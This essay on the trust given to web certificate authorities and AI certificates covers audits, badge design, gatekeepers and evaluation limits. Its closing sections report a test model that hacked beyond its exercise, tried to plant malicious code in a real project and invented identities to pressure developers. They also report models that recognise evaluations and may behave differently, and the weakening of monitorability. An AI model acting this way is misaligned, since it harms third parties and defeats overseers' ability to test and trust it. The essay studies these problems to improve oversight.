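eMudhra told the public that the weak keys had gone unnoticed through two independent audits. It is unclear whether either auditor examined those keys. When eMudhra applied to join Mozilla's root store, it attached an auditor's report on a ceremony for both root and subordinate keys, so it had used an auditor for subordinate keys at least once. A later auditor's report published by emSign covers the creation of root keys.

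In that later report, the auditor gave reasonable assurance that emSign had created the keys in a secure place and in suitable hardware, that several trusted people had shared control, and that they had followed emSign's own script. All of this could be true even if the script contained a mistake. eMudhra traced the weak keys to "a flaw in one step of the ceremony procedure", so an auditor who checked only that the staff had followed the procedure could have approved the result.

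CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) includes separate criteria for transporting and migrating keys. These cover the kind of work in which eMudhra's script went wrong, moving keys between pieces of hardware. But auditors usually examine controls and sample records, and a sample can easily leave out the records from one afternoon in April. Wayne found the problem with a much narrower check, testing the keys themselves.

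An older Indian case shows how little a root programme can learn from an audit statement. In 2014 India's National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government body that ran a CA, issued unauthorised certificates for 45 domain names belonging to Google and Yahoo. When NIC had applied to join Mozilla's root store, its auditor had stated that the audit followed Indian guidelines "equivalent to WebTrust 1.0". The PKI Consortium (2014) noted that this claim lacked detail. Its members were CAs that competed with NIC, but any other reader of the statement would have faced the same lack of detail.

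Audits may still prevent many failures that never become public, and a CA that expects an audit has a reason to keep its records in order. In these four cases, though, the decisive evidence came from a user, CT logs, public incident reports and a researcher. In each case, people could examine what the CA had actually produced.

On 30 October eMudhra appointed the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). eMudhra chose its own reviewer, as CAs choose their regular auditors. A published report could still show what the two earlier audits covered.

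### Objections to the browser makers' power

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla can each ruin a CA's web business, because few site owners will buy a certificate that fails in a major browser. The CA has no independent body to appeal to. Google's notice about G1 says the date may change if new information emerges, but Google would make that decision. Google has also run its own CA since 2017, so it judges its competitors.

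Emergencies justify some of this power. Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys 100 minutes after Google received the report, and waiting for a hearing would have left users exposed. The argument is weaker when a browser announces distrust that takes effect at a later date. Entrust had more than four months between the announcement and the cut-off, long enough for an independent panel to hear its case. Mozilla discusses CAs' failures on a public forum where they can reply, which provides part of what a panel would, but it still makes the final decision itself.

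A 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates from providers that EU governments supervise. Browser makers may take precautions against such a certificate only if they have substantiated concerns about security, and they must notify the authorities. Hundreds of security researchers had objected to a draft of the law because they feared it would stop browsers from acting against a bad CA.

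Governments can have reasons to protect a CA, so a government regulator would not necessarily have been a more neutral judge than Google. The Dutch state depended on DigiNotar when it asked for an exemption. After the eMudhra incident, India's IT ministry accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", while CERT-In, the government's computer security agency, warned that attackers could use the keys to impersonate websites and steal data.

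Critics also suspect that browser makers go easier on large CAs. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days and eMudhra's G3 root three days after Wayne's report, but Chrome accepted Symantec's certificates for three years after Google found the first mistake. The severity of the failures explains part of the difference. An attacker had used DigiNotar's certificates against real people, and anyone could have used eMudhra's keys, whereas nobody had shown that Symantec's mistakes harmed a user. But size also mattered, since Mozilla delayed Symantec's removal because so many popular sites still depended on it. A small CA with the same record would probably have had less time.

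The delay protected Symantec's customers more than Symantec, which left the business anyway. Site owners usually bear much of the burden when a CA fails, though they are no better able than anyone else to foresee the failure. Users reported to Mozilla Bugzilla that two Indian government websites would not load, and Mozilla's staff treated both reports as part of the eMudhra incident. InCommon, which provides certificates to American universities, announced on 10 November that its G1 issuer was "no longer viable for public trust" and asked its members to replace the affected certificates by the end of 16 November. anoni.net infers that InCommon was the large customer that had just moved from G3. If so, some universities had to replace their certificates twice within weeks.

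Software that already renews certificates every few months can switch to another CA with little work, and the shorter certificate lifetimes due in 2027 and 2029 will push more site owners to install such software. Automation won't help much with equipment that somebody has to update by hand, such as old payment terminals.

Symantec argued that every large CA had made mistakes and that Google had singled it out. Other CAs had made mistakes, but few had so often depended on outsiders to discover the full number. Entrust was right that a missing web address endangered nobody, and that a bank can't always replace thousands of certificates in five days. But if a CA decides for itself which rules matter, browser makers can't know what it will do about a serious fault.

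eMudhra has the weakest case, although it apologised, accepted that the flaw was its own and revoked the weak certificates well within the strictest deadline. eMudhra (2026) described its departure from the business as voluntary. By then Mozilla had removed one of its roots and Google was publicly investigating the other. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny and said that web certificates brought in only 1% of revenue while the cost of compliance kept rising. That last point is a fair warning to root programmes. If they keep adding rules, small CAs may leave, and the web will depend even more on a few large ones that are hard to remove.

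## Interface designs that state scope

Chrome recognised eMudhra's weak keys and refused them, so its users were protected without having to know what eMudhra was. A hospital choosing a chatbot gets much less help, because the vendor displays a badge and the hospital's staff have to work out for themselves what an auditor examined. A designer can put more information on the badge or leave some of the interpretation to software.

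### Warnings compared with badges

Browser makers have largely stopped marking safe connections and now warn about unsafe ones. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how users responded to more than 25 million full-page warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the threat. When the browser could not verify a secure connection, they continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

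Most of these rates are much better than those for signs that people have to notice for themselves. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent phishing emails to 60 people. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting one, and nobody who saw Firefox's, which also interrupted. The differences are large, though the groups were small.

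In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's warning. They simplified the text, added a bright blue button that took users back to safety, and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". Users turned back 30.9% of the time with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text and layout. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

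Users turned back more often, but they didn't understand the warning much better. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's website. Only 18% of those who read the new text gave the intended answer, bank statements, while 65% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. People read too much into the warning, much as they do with the padlock, but this mistake does less harm because it makes them more cautious.

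Getting users to understand a warning and getting them to obey it are separate goals. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) lists them separately and reports that a redesign of Firefox's warnings achieved both. A hospital could design its purchasing system to steer staff away from a bad choice they don't fully understand, but someone must first decide which choices are bad.

### Conditions that software can detect

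A browser can warn about an unencrypted connection because it can detect one. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will also show a full-page warning if a site's certificate depends on a P-256 CA key. Chrome can read the key type from the certificates, so it doesn't have to judge whether the site is honest.

Software could detect that Larkfield's certificate has expired, that the certifier has withdrawn it, or that the product isn't on the list in the scope statement. If Larkfield publishes the version of the model it is running, software could also detect that the model has changed since the last test. But no software can reliably detect that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about rare diseases. If any could, the hospital would run it and have little need for a certificate.

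Warnings also need to be rare and usually correct. Google's list of dangerous sites, which triggers the malware and phishing warnings, produces very few false alarms. But a badly configured server can easily trigger a warning about connection security when there is no attack. Akhawe and Felt found evidence that people who see warnings more often pay less attention to them.

This is partly why Chrome waited so long to interrupt people before unencrypted connections. According to Thompson and colleagues, roughly 30% to 45% of the pages Chrome loaded in 2015 were encrypted, rising to 95% to 99% by around 2020. Even now, Chrome by default doesn't interrupt users who open private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificates for these addresses are hard to get because many networks use the same ones, so a CA has no single owner to verify.

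AI certificates are not yet common enough for purchasing systems to warn whenever one is missing. Suppose 90 of every 100 AI products a hospital considers come from vendors without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the system warned about each of them, staff would soon learn to click past the warning. A warning that a certificate has expired or doesn't cover the product would appear less often and give staff something specific to ask the vendor about.

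A hospital could show such warnings and give no badge to vendors whose certificates are in order. This would avoid false reassurance but provide little reassurance of any kind. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues report that only 6% of respondents in the padlock survey mentioned the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the shop. Vendors would also have less reason to pay for an audit if they could not advertise the result.

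Badges are also weak because the person at risk may never see them. DeBlasio and colleagues point out that some unencrypted connections redirect the user before Chrome can display "Not Secure". Similarly, a patient who reaches Larkfield's chatbot through the hospital's own app never visits the page with Larkfield's badge.

### Icons and codes that lead to details

A neutral icon implies no promise and leaves the explanation to a panel behind it, but it is hard to get people to open the panel. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked where people would click to learn more about the shop, 81% of those who had already mentioned the padlock chose it, compared with 26% of the rest. When the tune icon replaced the padlock, the figures were 65% and 32%. The neutral icon seems to have attracted slightly more of the people who hadn't mentioned the padlock, but about two thirds of them still clicked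 elsewhere.

Buyers can miss details that packaging provides only through a QR code. The US Cyber Trust Mark is a government mark for internet-connected devices such as smart thermostats, with a QR code that leads to details. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, 2024) describes a study in which 518 people saw labels for imaginary thermostats. One design had only the mark and the code, while two others also had printed security and privacy information. Few people scanned the code. Half the participants had received a short explanation of the mark and the code, which helped them understand what the code was for but made them only a little more likely to scan it.

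Cranor and colleagues suggest that people who assume they know what a label covers have no reason to scan its code. An AI badge that links to a scope statement is likely to fail for the same reason. A nurse who already believes the badge means "tested for medical advice" won't click on it.

### Scope, dates and versions on the mark

When the scope is printed on the mark, readers don't have to click to find it. In the thermostat study, most participants correctly answered questions about information on the two more detailed labels. Participants also preferred those labels, as did the 60 device owners surveyed in a smaller study, *Ask the Consumers* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023).

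Earlier research on privacy labels produced a similar result. Kelley and colleagues turned companies' privacy policies into tables modelled on nutrition labels and tested them on 24 people in a laboratory. According to *IoT Security and Privacy Labels*, people who used the tables consistently picked the companies with strong privacy policies, while those who read ordinary policies did not.

The wording still has to be familiar. A survey of 2,500 American broadband customers tested a label the government proposed in 2016 (the survey's abstract appears beside *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* in a US government archive). Customers struggled to work out costs and compare plans, and technical terms confused them. A brief explanation made the terms usable, and the researchers' redesigned labels were easier to understand. "AI management system" would probably need an explanation too, because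 many readers could think it means a system that manages AI automatically.

There is less evidence on expiry dates and model versions. Some of the practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed asked how recent the test results were. Cranor and colleagues report that companies objected to printing details on packages because the details may go out of date. This is a fair objection for printed packages, but a website can update its badge. Larkfield's badge could read "Version 4.2, tested March 2026", and software could remove it when the company installs version 5.0.

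A version number won't help patients, who can't tell which version they are using. A hospital can ask, but it also needs to know what counts as a new version. Larkfield could rewrite the chatbot's instructions or switch off its content filter and still call the chatbot version 4.2, though either change might alter its answers considerably.

### Graded labels

*A Lemon by Any Other Label* divides security labels for devices into graded labels, descriptive labels, and binary labels, which a product either has or lacks. It finds little research on what makes them effective. Grades can distinguish a good product from a barely acceptable one, but readers may not know what the grade compares.

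The European energy label, for example, grades a television on how much power it uses for its screen size, so a large television with an A can use more electricity than a small one with a B. The label also states the electricity used per year, which is the better figure for comparing televisions of different sizes.

In *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels* (2015), Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist tracked the eye movements of 117 people in Switzerland as they chose one of four televisions and one of four freezers. Everyone had a table of product information, and about half also saw the energy labels. Some participants chose for themselves, and others for someone who wanted to use as little energy as possible. Among those choosing for someone else, 14 of 29 people with labels and 10 of 30 without them chose the television that used the least electricity. For the freezer, 24 of 29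 people with labels and 26 of 30 without them chose the one that used the least. Overall, the labels did not significantly affect how many people chose the lowest-energy product.

In Waechter and colleagues' study, the label drew more attention to the grade but doesn't seem to have made people ignore annual consumption, the more useful number. Among people choosing a low-energy television, the share of looks that went to the grade rose from 8% without the label to 17% with it, and the share that went to annual consumption rose slightly, from 14% to 16%. These figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the label can draw attention to the grade and away from actual consumption.

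A safety grade for AI could be misread in the same way if it compares products only with others of their kind. A chatbot that books appointments might get an A and one that diagnoses patients a B, but the A wouldn't measure whether the booking chatbot could diagnose anyone.

Vendors with poor grades may also hide them. In earlier research, Cranor and colleagues found that people preferred a device with no label to one whose label disclosed bad practices, because they didn't expect the unlabelled device to be as bad. A vendor with a D would do better to display nothing, unless the law required it to show the grade.

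### Detail that reassures without informing

The evidence on adding detail seems contradictory. Readers of the longer thermostat labels mostly answered correctly, but the extra text in Chrome's panel and on de Almeida and colleagues' longer label seems mainly to have reassured people.

These studies measured different things. In the thermostat study, participants answered questions using the label, such as what a device did with their data. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still believe that the label made a promise it didn't. In the padlock survey, participants chose every promise they thought the icon made, which is a much better way to reveal over-reading.

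The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. A table showing that one company sells customers' data and another keeps it private helps readers choose between them, while a list of seven principles that every certified product is supposed to meet does not, and may only make the label look more thorough.

The writer's aim matters too. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) studied how to explain trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that shield data from the rest of the machine. It notes that misunderstanding a security tool's limits can give people a false sense of security, but its explanations were meant more to increase transparency and comfort than to change behavior. A vendor's marketing department usually wants to reassure people too, so it has little reason to mention what nobody tested.

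A statement of what the examiner did not test is the most useful detail to add, and the one vendors are least likely to volunteer. Tausch and colleagues' robo-advisor certificate came with such a statement and did not raise trust. This hints that the statement may work, but the result could have other causes.

### Software that checks an attestation

A browser compares a website's certificate with the address the user asked for, so the user doesn't have to read the certificate. A hospital's purchasing software could make a similar comparison if examiners published their findings in machine-readable form. Cranor and colleagues propose a central, machine-readable registry for device labels, so that shops and consumer groups can build tools to compare products.

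Suppose the hospital wants evidence that Larkfield's chatbot won't reveal patient records. In December, the hospital's software compares that requirement with the laboratory's March report.

| Part of scope | Hospital's requirement | Laboratory's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Does not reveal patient records | Does not reveal patient records | Met |
| Object | Version 5.0, now in use | Version 4.2 | Not met |
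| Period | Tested in the past 12 months | Tested in March | Met |
| Depth | At least 1,000 hostile prompts | 2,000 hostile prompts | Met |
| Conditions | Polish, without the content filter | English, with the content filter | Not met |

The software shows the buyer that the report covers an old version and the wrong conditions. The buyer can then ask for a new test without finding either problem in a long document. If the report doesn't specify the language, the software should return "unknown" and not count the requirement as met.

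The browser has an advantage because the user supplies the requirement by opening a page, while the hospital has to write its own. If the hospital writes only "ISO/IEC 42001 certificate: yes", the software will repeat the mistake in the purchasing questionnaire. Depth of testing is especially hard to show in a table, since 2,000 prompts could all be variations on the same trick.

The software can also confirm that the laboratory signed the report, but not that the laboratory did the work well. For some claims, a tool could check the product itself. Cranor and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether a device encrypts its network traffic. Checking a chatbot on Larkfield's own servers would be harder, because the hospital can't directly see which model is answering.

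### Rewriting "ISO 42001 certified"

Until such software exists, vendors can at least write clearer badges. Suppose that Larkfield's certificate covers how it develops and supports its patient chatbot, and that an invented certifier called Alder carried out the audit. In place of "ISO 42001 certified", Larkfield could write:

> In February 2026, Alder audited how Larkfield develops and supports its patient chatbot and certified these processes to ISO/IEC 42001 until February 2029, subject to yearly checks. Alder did not test the chatbot's answers to patients.

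The first sentence names the organisation, the processes and the period. It also makes clear who examined them, whereas a reader of the original badge might think ISO did. "Audited how Larkfield develops and supports" is longer than "certified", but it's much harder to mistake for a claim about the product, a kind of claim that the rules on certification marks already forbid.

The second sentence can't list everything Alder didn't test, so it should name whatever readers are most likely to assume wrongly. For patients, that is probably the quality of the answers. A hospital buyer might be more likely to assume that the product complies with the EU AI Act, so the version in Larkfield's sales documents could mention that as well.

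Two sentences are too long for a small badge. "AI processes audited; answers not tested" would fit on most, although it leaves out the dates. Larkfield may not want the last three words on its home page, and probably wouldn't add them unless its certifier or customers insisted.

### A comprehension test for AI marks

Designers should test a mark on likely readers before using it. For Larkfield's badge, this means testing it with hospital buyers and patients separately, on the page where they would normally see it.

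Readers should first explain in their own words what the badge means, because a list of answers can suggest promises they hadn't thought of. They should then choose from a list that mixes the true promise with plausible false ones:

- An outside auditor examined how Larkfield manages its AI.
- Someone independent tested the chatbot's medical advice.
- The chatbot complies with the EU AI Act.
- Larkfield needs a new certificate before it changes the model.

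Only the first promise is true. The researchers can sort the answers into the groups from the padlock survey. Readers who choose only that promise are correct, those who choose it along with others are correct but expect too much, and those who choose only false ones are wrong. People who answer "don't know" need a separate group, because they haven't been misled, even though they learned nothing from the badge.

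A control group should answer the same questions about the page without the badge. Some people will assume that any medical chatbot on sale has passed a medical test, so the badge contributes to that belief only if the belief is more common among people who see the badge.

There is no agreed pass mark, but a reasonable one would require at least 80% of readers to choose only the true promise. Readers who see the badge should also be no more likely than the control group to believe that someone tested the medical advice. With 300 readers, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The padlock, at 11%, would fail. A badge for a product that could injure people should have to meet a higher standard than one for a tool that summarises meetings.

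Readers should also have to use what they have learned. The researchers could show them two chatbots, one from a vendor whose certificate covers only its applicant-ranking tool and one that a laboratory has tested on medical questions, and ask which has better evidence for its medical advice. If more readers choose the first chatbot when they see the badge, the badge does harm, even if they scored well on the list.

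If buyers pass and patients fail, Larkfield could keep the badge in its sales documents and remove it from the page where patients open the chatbot. If both groups fail, it should try the two sentences instead and test them the same way, since clearer wording can also mislead people in ways its author didn't expect.

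## Who could refuse or withdraw trust in an AI certificate

A badge can mislead even readers who understand it if its certifier stops auditing properly. Suppose Alder, Larkfield's certifier, begins selling certificates without proper audits. If Alder were a web CA, browser makers could stop accepting its certificates. A hospital would instead have to read about the scandal, remember that Alder issued Larkfield's certificate, and decide for itself what to do.

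Browser makers can refuse or withdraw trust in a website's certificate because their software sits between the user and the website on every visit. The Chrome Root Program does let a company override Google's cut-off of eMudhra's G1 root by configuring its own computers to keep trusting it. But most users never change such settings, so Google's decision usually stands.

Several kinds of organisation stand between AI vendors and the people who use their products, and each has some of a browser maker's power.

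| Candidate | What it can see | What it can refuse | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app as submitted, the developer's declarations and users' complaints | The app, for everyone who uses the store | Earns commission on sales and may offer rival apps |
| Cloud marketplace | The vendor's listing and, if it hosts the product, some technical changes | The listing or the hosting | Earns money from vendors and often sells its own AI |
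| Large corporate buyer | The documents and tests it can demand from suppliers | Its own purchases | Wants the product and may compete with the supplier |
| Government buyer | Much the same, sometimes with secret evidence as well | Public contracts | May depend on a supplier or favour domestic ones |
| Insurer | Applications for cover, and claims from many customers | Cover, or cover at the normal price | Earns premiums only if it accepts the risk |
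| Regulator | Documents it can legally demand and incident reports | Access to the market | Faces political pressure to attract or protect AI companies |

None of them seems to have publicly withdrawn trust from an AI certifier yet. But they have refused apps, suppliers and risks, which gives some idea of how they would use that power.

### App stores and cloud marketplaces

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores within hours, but they may not see what the app does. In November 2026 WIRED reported on more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which were sexual deepfake generators disguised as everyday tools such as language tutors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), a summary of the investigation, each newly downloaded app sent a server information about how its user had reached it, and the server sent back an instruction to show either the innocent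 version or the explicit one. Downloading the app after clicking an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opened the app without clicking the advertisement might have seen only the innocent version.

Apple tightened its App Store rules on sexual deepfakes (Moon, *Apple updates App Store rules*, 2026). Only weeks later, it removed 19 of the apps after the investigation (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026). Later that month, it also removed Talkie, a companion chatbot, after an outside investigation (AppleInsider, *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation*, 2026). In these cases, Apple could remove the apps once outsiders had found the problem, but its own review had not kept them out.

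Apple also relies on what developers tell it. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that AI companions offering romantic or sexual interactions will need an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027, based on new declarations from developers. A parent who sees the rating could easily think Apple had tested the chatbot's conversations.

A cloud company that hosts a product can see more, such as when the vendor switches to a different model. But Amazon sells its own models through Bedrock alongside those of other developers, so it would be judging its competitors, as Google does with CAs. Amazon's cloud business also got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, so it would cast doubt on that certificate if it stopped accepting Schellman's.

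### Large corporate buyers

Microsoft's purchasing system comes closest to the automatic check in a browser. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent assurance, either by paying for an assessment against the AI section of Microsoft's own requirements or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft gives each supplier a green or red status, and its purchasing software allows a purchase only if the status is green. If a supplier changes its profile and leaves the resulting tasks unfinished for 90 days, its status turns red, and Microsoft may also deactivate its account for payments.

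The two options are quite different examinations, and Microsoft wrote the requirements for only one. The guide requires a supplier of online software to submit an ISO 27001 certificate that covers the services it provides, but for AI systems it requires only "ISO 42001", without specifying the certificate's scope. Microsoft's staff may check the scope anyway. If they don't, Larkfield's status could turn green with a certificate that covers only its applicant-ranking tool, and Larkfield could then sell Microsoft a chatbot.

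Schellman could profit from either option. Its *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* describes the firm as both a preferred assessor for Microsoft's programme and an accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. This isn't improper, but if Schellman proved to be a bad certifier, Microsoft could not drop it without asking whether it still trusted the firm as an assessor.

Microsoft could probably add a list of accepted certifiers to its software easily. If it removed Alder from the list, Alder's clients would be marked red and need another form of assurance. This wouldn't help the hospital unless Microsoft published the decision, because the green and red statuses apply only to Microsoft's own suppliers.

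### Governments as buyers and regulators

Few companies buy on the scale of a government. The British government already requires Cyber Essentials certificates for some of its contracts, and a national health service could similarly require AI certificates and refuse Alder's. It would have to move more slowly than a browser maker, since public buyers usually have to publish their criteria and treat bidders equally. It might also hesitate if it depended on the supplier, as the Dutch state did with DigiNotar.

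Regulators can stop a product from being sold to anyone. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted, a member state can also restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, which is a close legal equivalent of distrust. After a withdrawal, certificates that the body should not have issued get no grace period. Its other certificates can remain valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the products pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This resembles the browsers' dated cut-offs.

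But most providers of the listed high-risk systems assess themselves, so there is no issuer to distrust and the regulator has to act against each product. Alder could also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being a notified body, and then its accreditor would have to act.

Regulators also need to find out about failures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the coverage and enforcement of the Act's incident reporting still lag behind those for aircraft and medicines.

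A government evaluator with no power over market access is in a much weaker position. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), an essay from a consultancy, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pre-release access. Anthropic has not explained why, and the decision may not have been entirely its own. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. If developers can decide whether to give an evaluator access, the evaluator can publish bad results from the tests it runs but can't require a developer to submit to testing.

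### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it relies on a worthless certificate, so it has more reason than most relying parties to check. It also sees claims from many customers and could eventually learn whether Alder's clients have more accidents than other certifiers' clients. If they do, the insurer could charge Alder's clients more or refuse to cover them.

So far, insurers have mostly made cruder distinctions. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard forms, available since January 2026, that let American insurers exclude generative AI from liability policies. Their definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. Larkfield's chatbot meets that definition with or without a certificate, so an insurer that used the broadest exclusion would give Larkfield no credit for an audit.

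Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use AI exclusions, but that it might take time to learn how widely insurers would apply them. In October the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Marsh has an interest in insurers offering cover because brokers earn money by arranging it.

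Some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI instead, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. One of them, CFC, added AI to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). An insurer that explicitly covers AI has more reason to ask what an auditor examined, because it can't later argue that the policy never included AI.

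Even a careful insurer would be slow to withdraw trust in a certificate, because claims can take years to arrive. A hospital that loses its insurance cover can also keep the chatbot running.

### Safety can't be checked like a domain name

A certificate authority's software can test whether an applicant controls example.com, and anyone with the necessary skill can repeat the test. But experts can examine the same evidence about an AI model and still disagree about how safe it is.

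In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Brinsa writes that in one case it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the developers, who refused.

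Anthropic and AISI each replayed the situation with other models. Brinsa reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI found that the newer models mentioned being tested far more often, and says it is unclear whether they are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

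A gatekeeper that wanted to punish an evaluator for a wrong result would first have to settle disputes like this one. Punishing misconduct would be easier. Browser makers distrusted Entrust mainly because it broke rules and promises, not because its certificates had harmed anyone. Similarly, Microsoft or a regulator could refuse Alder's certificates if Alder skipped audits or hid mistakes, without proving that any of its clients' chatbots were dangerous.

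### Products change after the examination

A web certificate contains a particular public key, so a website that switches to a new key needs a new certificate. The site's owner can rewrite every page without making the certificate inaccurate, because the CA never vouched for the pages.

An AI evaluation depends on things the vendor can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and version 5.2 of both came out ten weeks later, on 9 November. A product that always used the latest version could therefore go through several models between a certifier's yearly visits.

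Even knowing the exact underlying model isn't enough to identify what a tester examined. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. A test result for Mythos may therefore not apply to Fable.

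Brinsa proposes that approval cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and that someone check the evidence again when any of these changes. This would require a new check in cases like that of the chatbot that gained permission to cancel appointments after its test.

A vendor could partly automate this by computing a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its list of tools. The certificate would contain the fingerprint, and buyers' software would detect any mismatch. But Larkfield would compute the fingerprint on its own servers, so the hospital would still have to trust it. Strict matching would also invalidate the certificate whenever Larkfield corrected a spelling mistake in the chatbot's instructions. Someone would have to decide which changes matter, which isn't necessary when a browser checks a key.

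### Bad evaluations leave little public trace

Certificate Transparency works because the owner of a domain can recognise a false certificate, as Google did with Thawte's. A public log of AI certificates could similarly help if a vendor invented a certificate or a certifier issued one for the wrong product. But if Alder had skipped half its audit, the log entry would look normal and nobody outside would have a reason to question it.

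Evidence of a bad evaluation is usually in private records. Anthropic overlooked the fourth of its hacking incidents in its first search, and outsiders could not have searched the transcripts. The people whose systems the model had entered might have noticed something, but they could not have known that a badly configured test was the cause.

Companies also have reasons not to publish such records. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people suing it a list to work from, which it could avoid by saying little. Certificate authorities accepted public logging because browsers rejected certificates that weren't logged. A buyer as large as Microsoft could perhaps impose a similar condition on AI certifiers, but a single hospital could not.

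### Switching takes longer

A website that loses its CA can often get a new certificate the same day, and its visitors won't notice. If buyers stopped accepting Alder's certificates, Larkfield would need another certifier to repeat both stages of the audit, which could take months.

It would be harder still if a gatekeeper refused the model instead of the certifier. Larkfield may have written and tested its instructions for one developer's model, and a replacement could give different medical advice. If thousands of products depended on that model, a gatekeeper might also hesitate to refuse it, as browser makers hesitated to distrust Symantec.

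A dated cut-off works better for web certificates than for AI certificates, because web certificates issued just before the cut-off expire within 200 days. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Alder issued the day before a cut-off could stay in use for three years, with Alder still doing the yearly checks. Buyers would have to set an earlier end date for accepting it or ask another certifier to take over the checks.

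### Models that suspect a test

Developers designed the apps to hide their deepfake generators from reviewers, but an AI model may behave differently under examination even if no one intended it to.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, also gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

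A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to detecting such a change. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. By this measure, it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

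A model that suspects a test might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In AISI's study of the hacking incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

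Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 scenarios, and the model shows signs of suspecting a test in 960 of them but never misbehaves. If all 1,000 runs are equally informative, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in such scenarios. If only the 40 runs without any sign of suspicion are informative about ordinary use, that limit rises to about 7%. Even 7% may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the 40 scenarios may differ from the rest in other ways.

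The conditions that define a result's scope include whether the model suspects it is being tested. The laboratory can't reliably control this and can only partly observe it, whereas it can choose the test's language, turn the content filter on or off, and list both in its report. A finding that "the model did not attack anyone in 1,000 runs" may therefore hold only for situations that look like tests to the model. If the hospital's software checks whether the result covers ordinary use, the correct answer will often be "unknown".

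If a chatbot correctly identifies a rash in a test, it clearly has the knowledge to do so, and it has little obvious reason to withhold the answer from a real patient. Claims about what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will hide its mistakes or exceed its permissions, are more doubtful, and they are also the claims that people are most likely to want a safety certificate for.

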